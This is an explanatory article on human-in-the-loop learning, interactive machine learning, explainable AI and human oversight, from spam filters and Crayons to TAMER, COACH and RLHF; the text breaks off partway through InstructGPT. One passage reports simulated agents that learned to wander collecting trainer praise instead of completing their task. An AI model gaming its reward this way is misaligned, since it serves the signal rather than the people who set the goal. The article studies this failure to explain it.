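# Human-in-the-loop, interactive machine learning and explainable AI: how human oversight entered AI systems, and why much of it stays static

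## What are human-in-the-loop, interactive machine learning and explainable AI?

Human-in-the-loop, interactive machine learning and explainable AI are three overlapping approaches to building AI systems that keep people involved. A human-in-the-loop system needs human input to learn or act. In interactive machine learning, a user trains a system in short cycles, seeing what it does, correcting it and immediately seeing the effect. Explainable AI covers methods that give people reasons for a system's output or an understandable account of how the system works. Researchers and regulators now discuss all three in connection with human oversight, meaning a person's ability to know what an AI system is doing, influence it, and stop or overrule it.

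### Models, labels and batch training

An email spam filter uses a model, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers determine how an input (here, the text of a message) becomes an output. The output for a new message is a prediction, such as a 94% probability of spam. To train the model, engineers start with thousands of messages that people have sorted into "spam" and "not spam", and the tag on each message is its label. Training adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions match the labels well. A model that sorts inputs into categories, like this one, is called a classifier.

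In ordinary batch training, people supply the labels only once. *Interactive machine learning* (2001) describes the standard procedure as one in which a domain expert prepares the data and everything after that is automatic. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a messier process in practice, in which machine-learning practitioners collect data, choose which of its features the model will use, pick an algorithm, tune it, assess the result and often go back several steps. Subject experts influence the model only through these practitioners. In one project, practitioners grouped proteins by structure and showed the groups to biochemists, who objected that a cluster was too small or that two proteins did not belong together. The practitioners then adjusted the settings and called another meeting. They eventually grew frustrated enough to write algorithms that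 allowed many groupings in a single meeting.

### Information, influence and authority

Human oversight requires information, influence and authority. A person needs to know what the system is doing and where it is likely to go wrong. Their input must change what the system learns or does. They must also be able to stop or overrule it, which requires both a working control and permission to use it in their job.

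Explainable AI gives users information, such as which words led a filter to flag a message, but that information doesn't change the filter. Interactive machine learning mainly gives users influence over the model, though they also get some information from watching each new result. The term "human-in-the-loop" is too broad to match with a single need. Someone hired to label messages has influence over the model but no authority over its use, while an operator who must approve each action has authority but may have very little information to base the decision on.

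The EU's AI Act lists what overseers of "high-risk" systems, which include systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, must be able to do. According to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These requirements mostly concern information and authority. Overseers can influence a running system by intervening in it, but the list does not mention correcting what the system has learned.

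Meeting all three needs does not guarantee good oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. "Epistemic access" corresponds to information. "Causal power" covers influence and authority, and it rules out both the mere observer and the person with a stop button that does nothing. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the overseer's own state. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight will fail even if the stop button works perfectly.

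Oversight powers are usually divided among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and spreads it over several layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The radiologist may see the same error every day but be unable to remove it from the model.

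### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include handing over a task that the person should have kept. They treat overreliance as a behaviour, separate from the attitude of trust. The distinction is useful because someone short of time may rely on a system they do not much trust. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance.

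Automation bias is the tendency to take a machine's cue instead of looking for oneself, and it underlies much overreliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system failed to flag, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. With a spam filter, opening a fraudulent message because it reached the inbox is an omission error, while deleting a genuine invoice unread because it was in the spam folder is a commission error.

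Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation long before current AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note with some surprise that it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

Wrong advice from a machine can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced, so experience offered only partial protection. Because the researchers simulated the product, the experiment measures how people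 respond to supposed AI advice, not the error rate in real hospitals.

### Where the definitions overlap

Researchers distinguish these approaches in different ways. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) sorts them by who controls the learning. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. In interactive machine learning, the user and the system exchange information often and closely. In machine teaching, a domain expert directs the process. The paper also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer, as interactive machine learning. If interactive machine learning requires users to see the effect of a correction immediately, most RLHF does not qualify, because the people who compare a language model's answers do not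 normally see the model change in response.

Even the spam button is hard to classify. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) describes a person who marks an email as spam as one of many humans in the loop of an active learning system, but the user picks that message, not the algorithm. Other designs deliberately combine approaches. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) adds explanations to active learning because the usual interface shows annotators almost nothing about the model. The name of an approach is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight a system allows, which depends on what the person in it can see, change and stop.

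### A spam filter that changes, and a user who changes

In a static design, the model, its explanations and the division of control between person and system do not change with what either learns during use. For example, a static spam filter trained in January still uses the same model in December. The user can move a legitimate message out of the spam folder, and so has authority over each case, but the filter will misfile the next one like it.

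One-way adaptation is change over time in only one partner. Usually the machine changes, as when a spam filter retrains each time the user presses the spam button. In 2008, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues already cited the filter in Apple's Mail program as an example in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, and contrasted it with the traditional practice in which experts build a system offline and then deploy it. Sometimes only the human changes. For example, the filter does not change, but its user notices that it misfiles foreign invoices and starts to check for them. The user has improved their mental model, meaning their beliefs about what the system does well and where it fails.

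In mutual adaptation, each partner changes in response to the other. A user marks a shop's newsletters as spam, and the filter begins to divert similar mail, including the shop's receipts. The user finds a missing receipt in the spam folder, moves it back to the inbox, and learns to check the folder after buying something. They also realize that their idea of spam was too crude, because they wanted to block the shop's advertisements, not all its mail. From then on they mark messages differently, and the filter trains on labels that match what they want.

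*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a reciprocal process of this kind, in which the machine learns from the user's data while the user learns, round by round, which examples teach it best. However, as Stumpf and colleagues point out, most systems let users indicate only that a prediction was wrong, or what it should have been. A user who has worked out how advertisements differ from receipts cannot explain the difference to the filter and has to keep supplying examples.

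Mutual adaptation does not always leave the person in charge. Amershi and colleagues describe how students trained Wekinator, a system that turns gestures into sounds. The students learned to give it clearer examples, but some also changed their goals to match what the system could do. This is harmless for a musical instrument, and perhaps even interesting, but a user who stops expecting foreign invoices to arrive has adapted to the spam filter in the same way.

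### From Licklider to agents

The idea of a close partnership between person and computer is older than most of machine learning. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed that people would choose the goals, judge the results and handle the rare cases that no program covered, while computers did the routine work. He distinguished this from "semi-automatic" systems, in which operators mainly do the jobs that engineers failed to automate.

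Expert systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers built them from if-then rules drawn from specialists, and some, such as the medical program MYCIN, could display the rules behind their advice. Work on active learning grew in the 1990s. In *Interactive machine learning* (2000), Ware, Frank and colleagues had users build classifiers themselves through a simple visual display. Forty years after Licklider, they named a "symbiosis" of user and algorithm as the challenge still ahead. In 2003 Fails and Olsen presented Crayons, a tool for training image classifiers by painting on pictures. Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with bringing the term "interactive machine learning" into human-computer interaction, although Ware's group had already used it in the 2001 version of their paper, published in a journal of that field.

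DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also took its modern form in 2017, and from 2022 companies used it to turn language models into chat assistants. By 2025 and 2026, attention had moved to agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Gaube and colleagues list them among the developments that require new forms of oversight.

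Many of the people behind these developments had goals other than human oversight. Licklider wanted to think faster. In 1957 he logged his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparatory tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and making other people's figures comparable. Active learning was judged by whether it reached a target accuracy with fewer labels. The tool in *Interactive machine learning* (2003) was meant to let designers build camera-based interfaces without having to know image processing. None of these goals requires anyone to be able to stop the finished system, or even to know what it is doing. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) observed that human-in-the-loop work still typically treats people as oracles that supply labels or as sources of domain knowledge. This role is closer to operating a semi-automatic system than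 to supervising one.

Oversight had its own research tradition, called "supervisory control". For decades, engineers and psychologists had studied how operators monitor automated processes in settings such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Rahwan brought this tradition together with interactive machine learning and distinguished using people to improve a system's accuracy from using them to regulate its behaviour. A person in the regulating role can catch misbehaviour, as when a credit-scoring system rejects an adult because somebody mistyped their age, and can also be held accountable when things go wrong.

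### Whose interests does the person in the loop serve?

Rahwan mainly argues that putting a person in the loop does not settle whose interests the system serves. The arrangement works well when everyone shares the goal, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot and everyone on board wants to land safely. But systems with wide effects divide benefits and burdens between groups. For example, self-driving software that puts too much weight on passengers' safety leaves pedestrians with more of the risk. A human operator can check whether the cars keep to a given balance, but has no special standing to choose that balance for everyone else. Rahwan therefore called for "society-in-the-loop", which adds a social contract to human-in-the-loop control, so that the people affected agree on the trade-offs and on who bears the burdens.

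His remedy is less developed than his diagnosis. He and his co-authors had collected more than 30 million decisions from the public on dilemmas facing driverless cars. Regulators can learn from these what people prefer, but the decisions are not an agreement between those people. He said that the tools for programming and monitoring such a contract had yet to be built. The diagnosis does not depend on the remedy, however, and it applies even to spam. Many recipients share one filter, and each click on the spam button helps to train it for all of them. If enough bored readers mark a charity's appeals as spam, the appeals may stop reaching people who wanted them. Thousands of people may have helped to train the filter, but the charity and its willing donors had no say in the result.

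## How did people come to teach classifiers directly?

In batch training, people label thousands of examples before anyone knows which labels will improve the model, and many barely do. A spam filter that already recognises lottery scams gains almost nothing from another hundred of them. To make better use of human effort, researchers tried active learning, where the algorithm picks the examples, and interactive machine learning, where the user does.

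### Active learning

Active learning starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and then repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm trains a model on the labels collected so far.
2. The model makes a prediction for every example in the pool, and the algorithm scores each example by how much its label is likely to help.
3. A person, whom researchers call the "oracle", labels the example with the highest score.
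4. The algorithm adds that label to the training set and trains the model again.

A common score is the model's uncertainty, which entropy measures in bits. If the model gives an email a probability p of being spam, the entropy of that prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when p is 0.5, as with a coin toss. Suppose the pool holds three emails with spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.20. Their entropies are about 0.29, 0.99 and 0.72 bits, so the algorithm picks the second for a person to label. With only two categories, the email with the highest entropy is always the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. The formula is more useful with many categories, because it adds up one term for each.

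Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If 1,000 emails are sorted by how many links they contain, and every email past some point is spam while every email before it is legitimate, the boundary can fall in 1,001 places. In a binary search, a person labels the middle email, then the middle of the half that can still contain the boundary, and so on. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so about ten labels find the boundary exactly. Ten labels on randomly chosen emails would narrow it only to a gap of roughly 170 emails on average. Real emails differ in thousands of ways and don't line up in a single order, so the real savings are usually much smaller.

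The search also depends on correct answers. Suppose the boundary comes after email 300, and the person wrongly labels email 500 as legitimate. The search moves to emails 501 to 1,000, which are all spam. Even if every later answer is correct, it settles on a boundary just after email 500 and lets 200 spam messages through. The later answers are all consistent with the mistake, so the search can't detect it.

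If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to about 75%, but uses up to 30 labels. Repetition also helps only with random slips, because someone who misunderstands what counts as spam will give the same wrong answer all three times.

Tegen, Davidsson and Persson point out that interactive systems often ignore this uncertainty and assume that feedback is always correct, which is typically untrue in practice, especially when the person has a heavy workload. Some algorithms allow for errors. The 2022 review *Interactive machine learning* describes a method in which the algorithm proposes a whole model, and the user either accepts it or points out a specific mistake. The method works as long as the feedback is right more than half the time.

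Active learning also limits oversight, because an algorithm that selects its most uncertain predictions for people to label will leave out its confident mistakes. If a filter gives a foreign supplier's invoice a 98% probability of being spam, the invoice goes to the bottom of the list of emails to label, and the person doing the labelling may never see it.

### Drawing and painting a classifier

Ware, Frank and colleagues presented building a classifier by hand, in *Interactive machine learning* (2001), as a natural way to bring a person's background knowledge into the model. Their classifier was a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of tests. Ware's *userClassifier*, a software package that implements the idea, shows the user a scatter plot of the data on two attributes the user chooses. The user draws a polygon around a group of points to split the data in two, and can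 then split each part again. At any branch, the user can also have an ordinary learning algorithm finish the work.

The method works when a couple of attributes are enough to separate the categories. *Interactive machine learning*, the group's 2000 working paper, reported that in such cases even users who knew little about the subject often built classifiers as good as those from leading algorithms. The method does badly when the category depends on many attributes in combination. For example, a card payment might be suspicious only for a certain mix of amount, hour, country and shop, which no two-dimensional plot will show.

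Crayons required less of its users. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), describe how someone with no knowledge of machine learning could train Crayons to find, say, hands in a camera image. The user creates a "crayon" for each category, such as skin and background, and paints a few strokes of each onto a photograph. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels, then overlays the photograph with semi-transparent colours showing how it classified every pixel. If part of the wall is classified as skin, the user paints some of the wall with the background crayon and trains the classifier again.

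This loop is useful only if it is fast. Fails and Olsen wanted retraining to take one to three seconds, which ruled out the neural networks of the time. They used decision trees instead, and sped up training by considering only the middle fifth of each feature's values when choosing where to split the data. This produced somewhat worse trees, but users could correct the errors so quickly that they reached a good classifier sooner.

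Fails and Olsen tested Crayons on four problems that they had previously solved by ordinary programming. Five users worked on each until the classifier agreed with a hand-labelled version of the images on 98% of pixels. Tracking a laser spot took 39 seconds on average and finding skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. Users who painted a little and checked the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot before looking. Fails and Olsen acknowledged that five people were too few for statistical significance. They also measured agreement on the training images, so the times show how quickly people could make the classifier fit those pictures but give little indication of how it would perform in a new room.

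Amershi and colleagues describe the updates in such systems as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes right after the user's input, and the change is small and affects only one aspect of the model. A user can therefore connect a particular correction with its effect. Seeing the result also lets the user catch mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. If Crayons labels a patch of wall as skin, the error is visible on the screen, and four of the five users said they mainly looked at what the classifier was getting right and wrong.

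Letting users choose the examples has its own drawbacks. In a talk called *Interactive machine learning*, Olsen noted that having a user in such a tight loop changes the distribution of the training data. Users paint where they notice errors, so their examples are not a fair sample of what the camera will see. They may also not know where to look next. Crayons did not tell users which pixels to label or when they were done, and *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Olsen's university, addresses both problems. The thesis adds active learning to Crayons, compares seven ways of choosing pixels, and includes an estimate of accuracy to help users decide when to stop. The algorithm suggests where to look, and the user can still paint elsewhere.

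### How people behave as teachers

The people in these systems turned out to be poor substitutes for an oracle. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which Cakmak's group had people teach a robot by showing it examples. Active learning saved labels and helped the robot learn faster, but its teachers found the constant questions annoying and one-sided. Some admitted that they had begun to "turn their brain off", and they ended up understanding less about how the robot learned, although a person needs that understanding to oversee a system.

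The same group addressed this by limiting when the robot could ask questions. In one version it asked only under certain conditions, such as when the teacher's own examples were not very useful. In another it waited until the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?" The robot learned as quickly in both versions as when it asked constantly, and people enjoyed the teaching more. They liked the second version best because it gave them full control of the questions. At least for this task, people could control the exchange without slowing the robot's learning.

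People's feedback is also biased in a consistent direction. In some experiments, people trained software agents with rewards and punishments, a forerunner of the preference feedback that later trained language models. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people gave much more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone confirmed this and showed how it could cause training to fail. Their users were teaching a simulated frog to reach water, which ended the exercise. An agent trying to maximize its total reward could collect more by wandering around and receiving steady praise than by reaching the water, so many agents learned to avoid it. This happened because the algorithm treated encouragement as a measurement, not because anyone had given a wrong label in the ordinary sense. Knox and Stone eventually designed an algorithm that could cope with such encouragement.

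Users also used feedback controls in ways the designers had not intended. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent to bake a cake, and told them they could reward what it had done but could not tell it what to do next. People still rewarded objects they wanted the agent to pick up, such as an empty bowl. When the researchers changed the system to accept this as guidance, the agent learned significantly better. Stumpf and colleagues showed people a paper mock-up of an email classifier and let them comment freely. In many of the roughly 500 comments, people went beyond labels and suggested new features or different weights for existing ones. This work led towards systems that let people correct a model's explanations.

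Finally, teachers change while they teach. A professional cellist who was training the gesture system Wekinator to recognise her bowing discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Someone who learns this halfway through has already given the model examples they would now give differently. In Amershi and colleagues' own experiments with CueFlik, a tool for teaching a computer visual concepts such as "product photo", users who could undo steps and return to earlier models built better models in the same amount of time. One participant compared working without this option to typing without a backspace key.

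Giving people more information does not always make them better teachers. Rosenthal and Dey found that people labelled most accurately when they saw an example's context and the model's prediction, but not the model's uncertainty. Showing the prediction is also risky, because if people simply agree with it, their labels repeat the model's output and correct nothing. Amershi and colleagues chose these studies to argue that machine-learning researchers should study users, and did not attempt an exhaustive survey. The studies show that several standard assumptions about human teachers can fail, but not how often they fail in practice.

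### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is one response to these findings. It focuses more on making the person who builds a model effective than on improving the learning algorithm. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* traces it to work by Simard and colleagues in 2017, who borrowed the programming practices of breaking a problem into parts, building in modules and keeping track of versions. Someone teaching an email system to recognise receipts might first teach it to find order numbers and prices, check each part, and then combine them. If the result gets worse, they can return to an earlier version.

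Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, distinguishes teaching from training. Training provides examples of inputs with the right outputs. Teaching also uses definitions, concepts, demonstrations, procedures and tests, as people do when they teach each other. He compares labelling to grinding beef so that it fits through a small tube and expecting a machine at the other end to reassemble the steak. Labelling also works badly with experts, because they seem to hate being used as oracles and their use of a category drifts over time. He proposes letting experts teach systems without a machine-learning specialist in between. This requires transparent systems that can explain themselves, accept several kinds of teaching and retrain in a few seconds.

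Pinhanez admitted that the deep learning of his day met none of these requirements well. His main illustration is an imaginary community of nutritionists who teach a diet assistant for people with diabetes. His best real example is the simple chatbot builder, where users list sample sentences and link them to an action. People with little knowledge of machine learning had used such tools to make hundreds of thousands of chatbots, though he conceded that the format limited the chatbots' depth and quality.

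He also wrongly expected deep learning to run into a "winter", partly because so many problems lacked suitable data. Developers found ways to train very large models mostly on unlabelled text, and people can now give such a model a definition or an instruction in ordinary language. This looks rather like the teaching that Pinhanez wanted. However, an instruction typed into a chat assistant normally affects only how the model responds in that setting and doesn't change the numbers it learned in training.

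### Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop

Machine teaching gives people more influence over the model, but a person can influence a system heavily without making its decisions. Natarajan and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" hides this difference. They compare a video recommender with a system that advises a doctor. Users can correct the recommender, but it decides what to show. The medical system might warn that a patient about to receive steroids for knee pain has diabetes, and the doctor then decides whether to change the prescription. The clinic would still treat patients without the software. They call this second arrangement AI-in-the-loop and say that several systems described as human-in-the-loop belong in this group.

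The label affects how people should evaluate a system. If the AI decides, it makes sense to start with its accuracy and to worry about whether the people correcting it are reliable. If a person decides, researchers need to find out whether the AI improves those decisions, by comparing outcomes such as patients' health with and without it. A more accurate diagnostic model could easily fail to improve treatment if doctors ignore it or misread its output.

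The distinction is helpful but harder to apply than the two examples suggest. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation, although people confirm the alerts, and they accept that one task is often part of another. For example, checking for drug interactions may suit automation, while the wider diagnosis needs a doctor in charge. They also do not count how many systems are mislabelled. More seriously, formal authority does not show who decides in practice. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had complete authority over their ratings, so their system was formally AI-in-the-loop, but the software's suggestion determined the outcome in many of the cases with wrong advice.

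### Human in the Latent Loop

Recent research has extended direct teaching to the internal representations of neural networks. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its latent representation, before it makes a prediction. Inputs with similar lists sit close together in latent space. Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025), in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, built a tool that displays this space as a two-dimensional scatter plot during training. Each dot is an example, coloured by category, and a black border marks a mistake. Users can drag dots or clusters to where they think the examples belong.

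Dragging a dot changes the network only indirectly, through training. The tool measures how the user's changes affect each cluster's centre, spread and distance from the others. It then adds a penalty to the training objective when the network's own arrangement differs from the user's. Geissler and colleagues weighted this penalty to balance the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, so the trained network is a compromise between the user's arrangement and the labelled data.

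They tested the tool with 14 people on two standard datasets, one of small photographs in ten categories and one of wearable-sensor readings from various physical activities. Participants could rearrange the plot at four fixed points in training. Compared with training without human input, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points to 87.3% on the photographs and by about 2.2 points to 75% on the sensor data. Every participant's model beat this baseline.

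These gains are weaker evidence for human intuition than they seem. Participants saw their model's score after each round, and Geissler and colleagues used the same validation data for the final comparison, so people could tailor their changes to that data. Participants also used contradictory strategies. Many pulled clusters apart, some moved similar categories together, and a few reversed their approach when it did not improve the score enough. If nearly any strategy helps, part of the benefit may come from the added penalty rather than from what people know about aeroplanes and birds. A comparison with automatic or random rearrangements could have tested this.

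The participants' comments were mixed. One said the model was "not so much a black box anymore" and found the tool easy to use, but was also sure they were doing something wrong. Geissler and colleagues recommend showing users what each change did to the model, which Crayons had done twenty years earlier by colouring the photograph. Showing this is much harder when the user is moving dots in a flattened picture of a neural network. Geissler and colleagues also warn that a user with too much influence could make the model conform to personal biases.

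### What stays fixed

Direct teaching usually takes place within limits that the user cannot change, such as a fixed set of categories. HILL's users can move the bird cluster away from the aeroplane cluster, but they cannot add a category for drones. Crayons lets users invent their own categories, but its roughly 175 features describe only the colours of a pixel and its surroundings, so more painting will not teach it to tell a fist from an open hand. When the designer is satisfied, Crayons exports the classifier into another program. The designer can return later with new images and paint corrections, but the people who use the finished program cannot.

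Designers also decide which kinds of feedback a system accepts, such as a label, a brushstroke or a dragged dot. Some research tools accept more kinds. ManiMatrix, which Amershi and colleagues describe, shows users a table of the classifier's errors and lets them say which ones to reduce. Someone could use it to make a spam filter less likely to discard real mail, but users can only trade one listed error against another.

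The assumption of one correct answer is harder to notice because it is part of the method. Pinhanez points out that traditional machine learning assumes expert knowledge is coherent, although experts in health, law and science often disagree. When the nutritionists in his imaginary example gave contradictory advice, it would be sent back to them to discuss, but most training methods have no such step. Suppose three colleagues share the spam filter from the binary-search example. Two think spam begins after email 300, and the third thinks it begins after email 600. A majority vote puts the boundary at 300 and treats the third person's labels for the emails in between as mistakes, however carefully and consistently that person chose them.

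## How did human feedback come to train agents and language models?

Labels work well for sorting emails but are less useful for a robot crossing a room, which takes hundreds of small actions, few of them right or wrong on their own. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that scores the results. Somebody normally has to write a formula for the reward. This is easy when a video game already keeps score, but nobody has a formula for how tidy a table is or how helpful an answer is.

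People can supply what the formula lacks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) distinguishes between demonstrating a task, intervening to prevent a catastrophic action, and evaluating what the agent does. Evaluation requires the least skill, since someone who can't fly a helicopter can often still tell a good landing from a bad one.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's praise

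Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. An agent that tries to collect as much praise as possible over time can end up like the simulated frog that avoided the water because wandering earned more encouragement. TAMER avoids this by treating each key press as a label on what the agent has just done. It repeats three steps:

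1. The agent acts, and the trainer may press a key.
2. The program compares this signal with the one it predicted and adjusts its model of the trainer to reduce the error.
3. In the next situation, the program predicts how the trainer would respond to each available action, and the agent takes the one with the highest prediction.

The program learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or left. It also has to allow for slow human reactions. In Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a steep hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press responded to something the agent did 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier and spread the credit evenly over that interval, which covers two or three actions.

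Agents trained with human feedback learned to play Tetris quickly, but their peak performance was far below that of some other algorithms. In Knox and Stone's study, nine people trained agents after being told to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of training. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. One algorithm that learned from the game's own score was clearing 5 lines per game by then and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

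The results were less dramatic when nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. Their agents beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. From the sixth game on, most agents played with a fixed strategy, although no engineer had frozen them and their trainers could still have pressed keys to give feedback.

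### COACH: praise depends on what the agent does now

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

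The dog could not actually learn. In every group, it behaved as described for two rounds and then took the detour in the third. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and they rated the same step differently depending on what they had seen the dog do before. The first step of the detour received an average of 9.8 for the formerly bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog.

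MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking the action − value expected from the agent's current behaviour

Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, but about 6 − 10 = −4 for one that nearly always takes the shortest permitted route. As a dog learns to take the shortest permitted route, that route's advantage falls towards zero, so a trainer who follows the formula gradually praises the dog less and can eventually stop.

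The experiment supports the general idea better than the formula. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average rating, perhaps because participants were annoyed that it had learned nothing. According to the formula, the good dog's lapse should have received the lowest rating, but the difference between the two dogs' ratings was not statistically significant.

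The team's algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to change the agent's behaviour directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely, punishment makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. TAMER instead tries to predict the size of the feedback signal, so praise can make an action less likely if it is smaller than predicted. In one demonstration, the trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rapid rewards, which the program added together, and then taught it to move towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted value of staying still fell below that of moving.

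With COACH, a trainer taught a real robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between two objects. TAMER learned only the three that did not require combining simpler behaviours. The only trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked, so this is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when trainers give the advantage feedback it was designed for. The paper proposed a variant that provably converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

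### Learning from comparisons

Both methods need a person to watch while the agent learns. That is practical for two minutes of robot training, but not for an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the human work by using people's comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. The agent then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

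Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the rewards that the reward model predicted. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The system retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. People needed to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had developed in 1952. If the reward model gives clips A and B total rewards of r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

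P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the rewards for A and B are 1.2 and 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 3.32 / 4.54, or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training corrects the rewards more strongly.

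The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. A comparison therefore shows which output is better but not whether either is acceptable, and a rater who sees two dangerous manoeuvres can only pick the less dangerous one or decline to choose. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the prediction in this example to about 0.71.

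The system used a form of active learning to choose pairs of clips for people to judge. It trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved substantially on most of them, but the Q*bert agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human raters come from a single run per task, so they are less certain than the averages for simulated raters.

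The method also worked on tasks for which nobody had a reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this approach to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. Given an instruction, GPT-3 often continued it with more text of the same kind instead of carrying it out. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained a new model, InstructGPT, in three stages:

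1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs to compare. This dataset had about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated anything in this stage.

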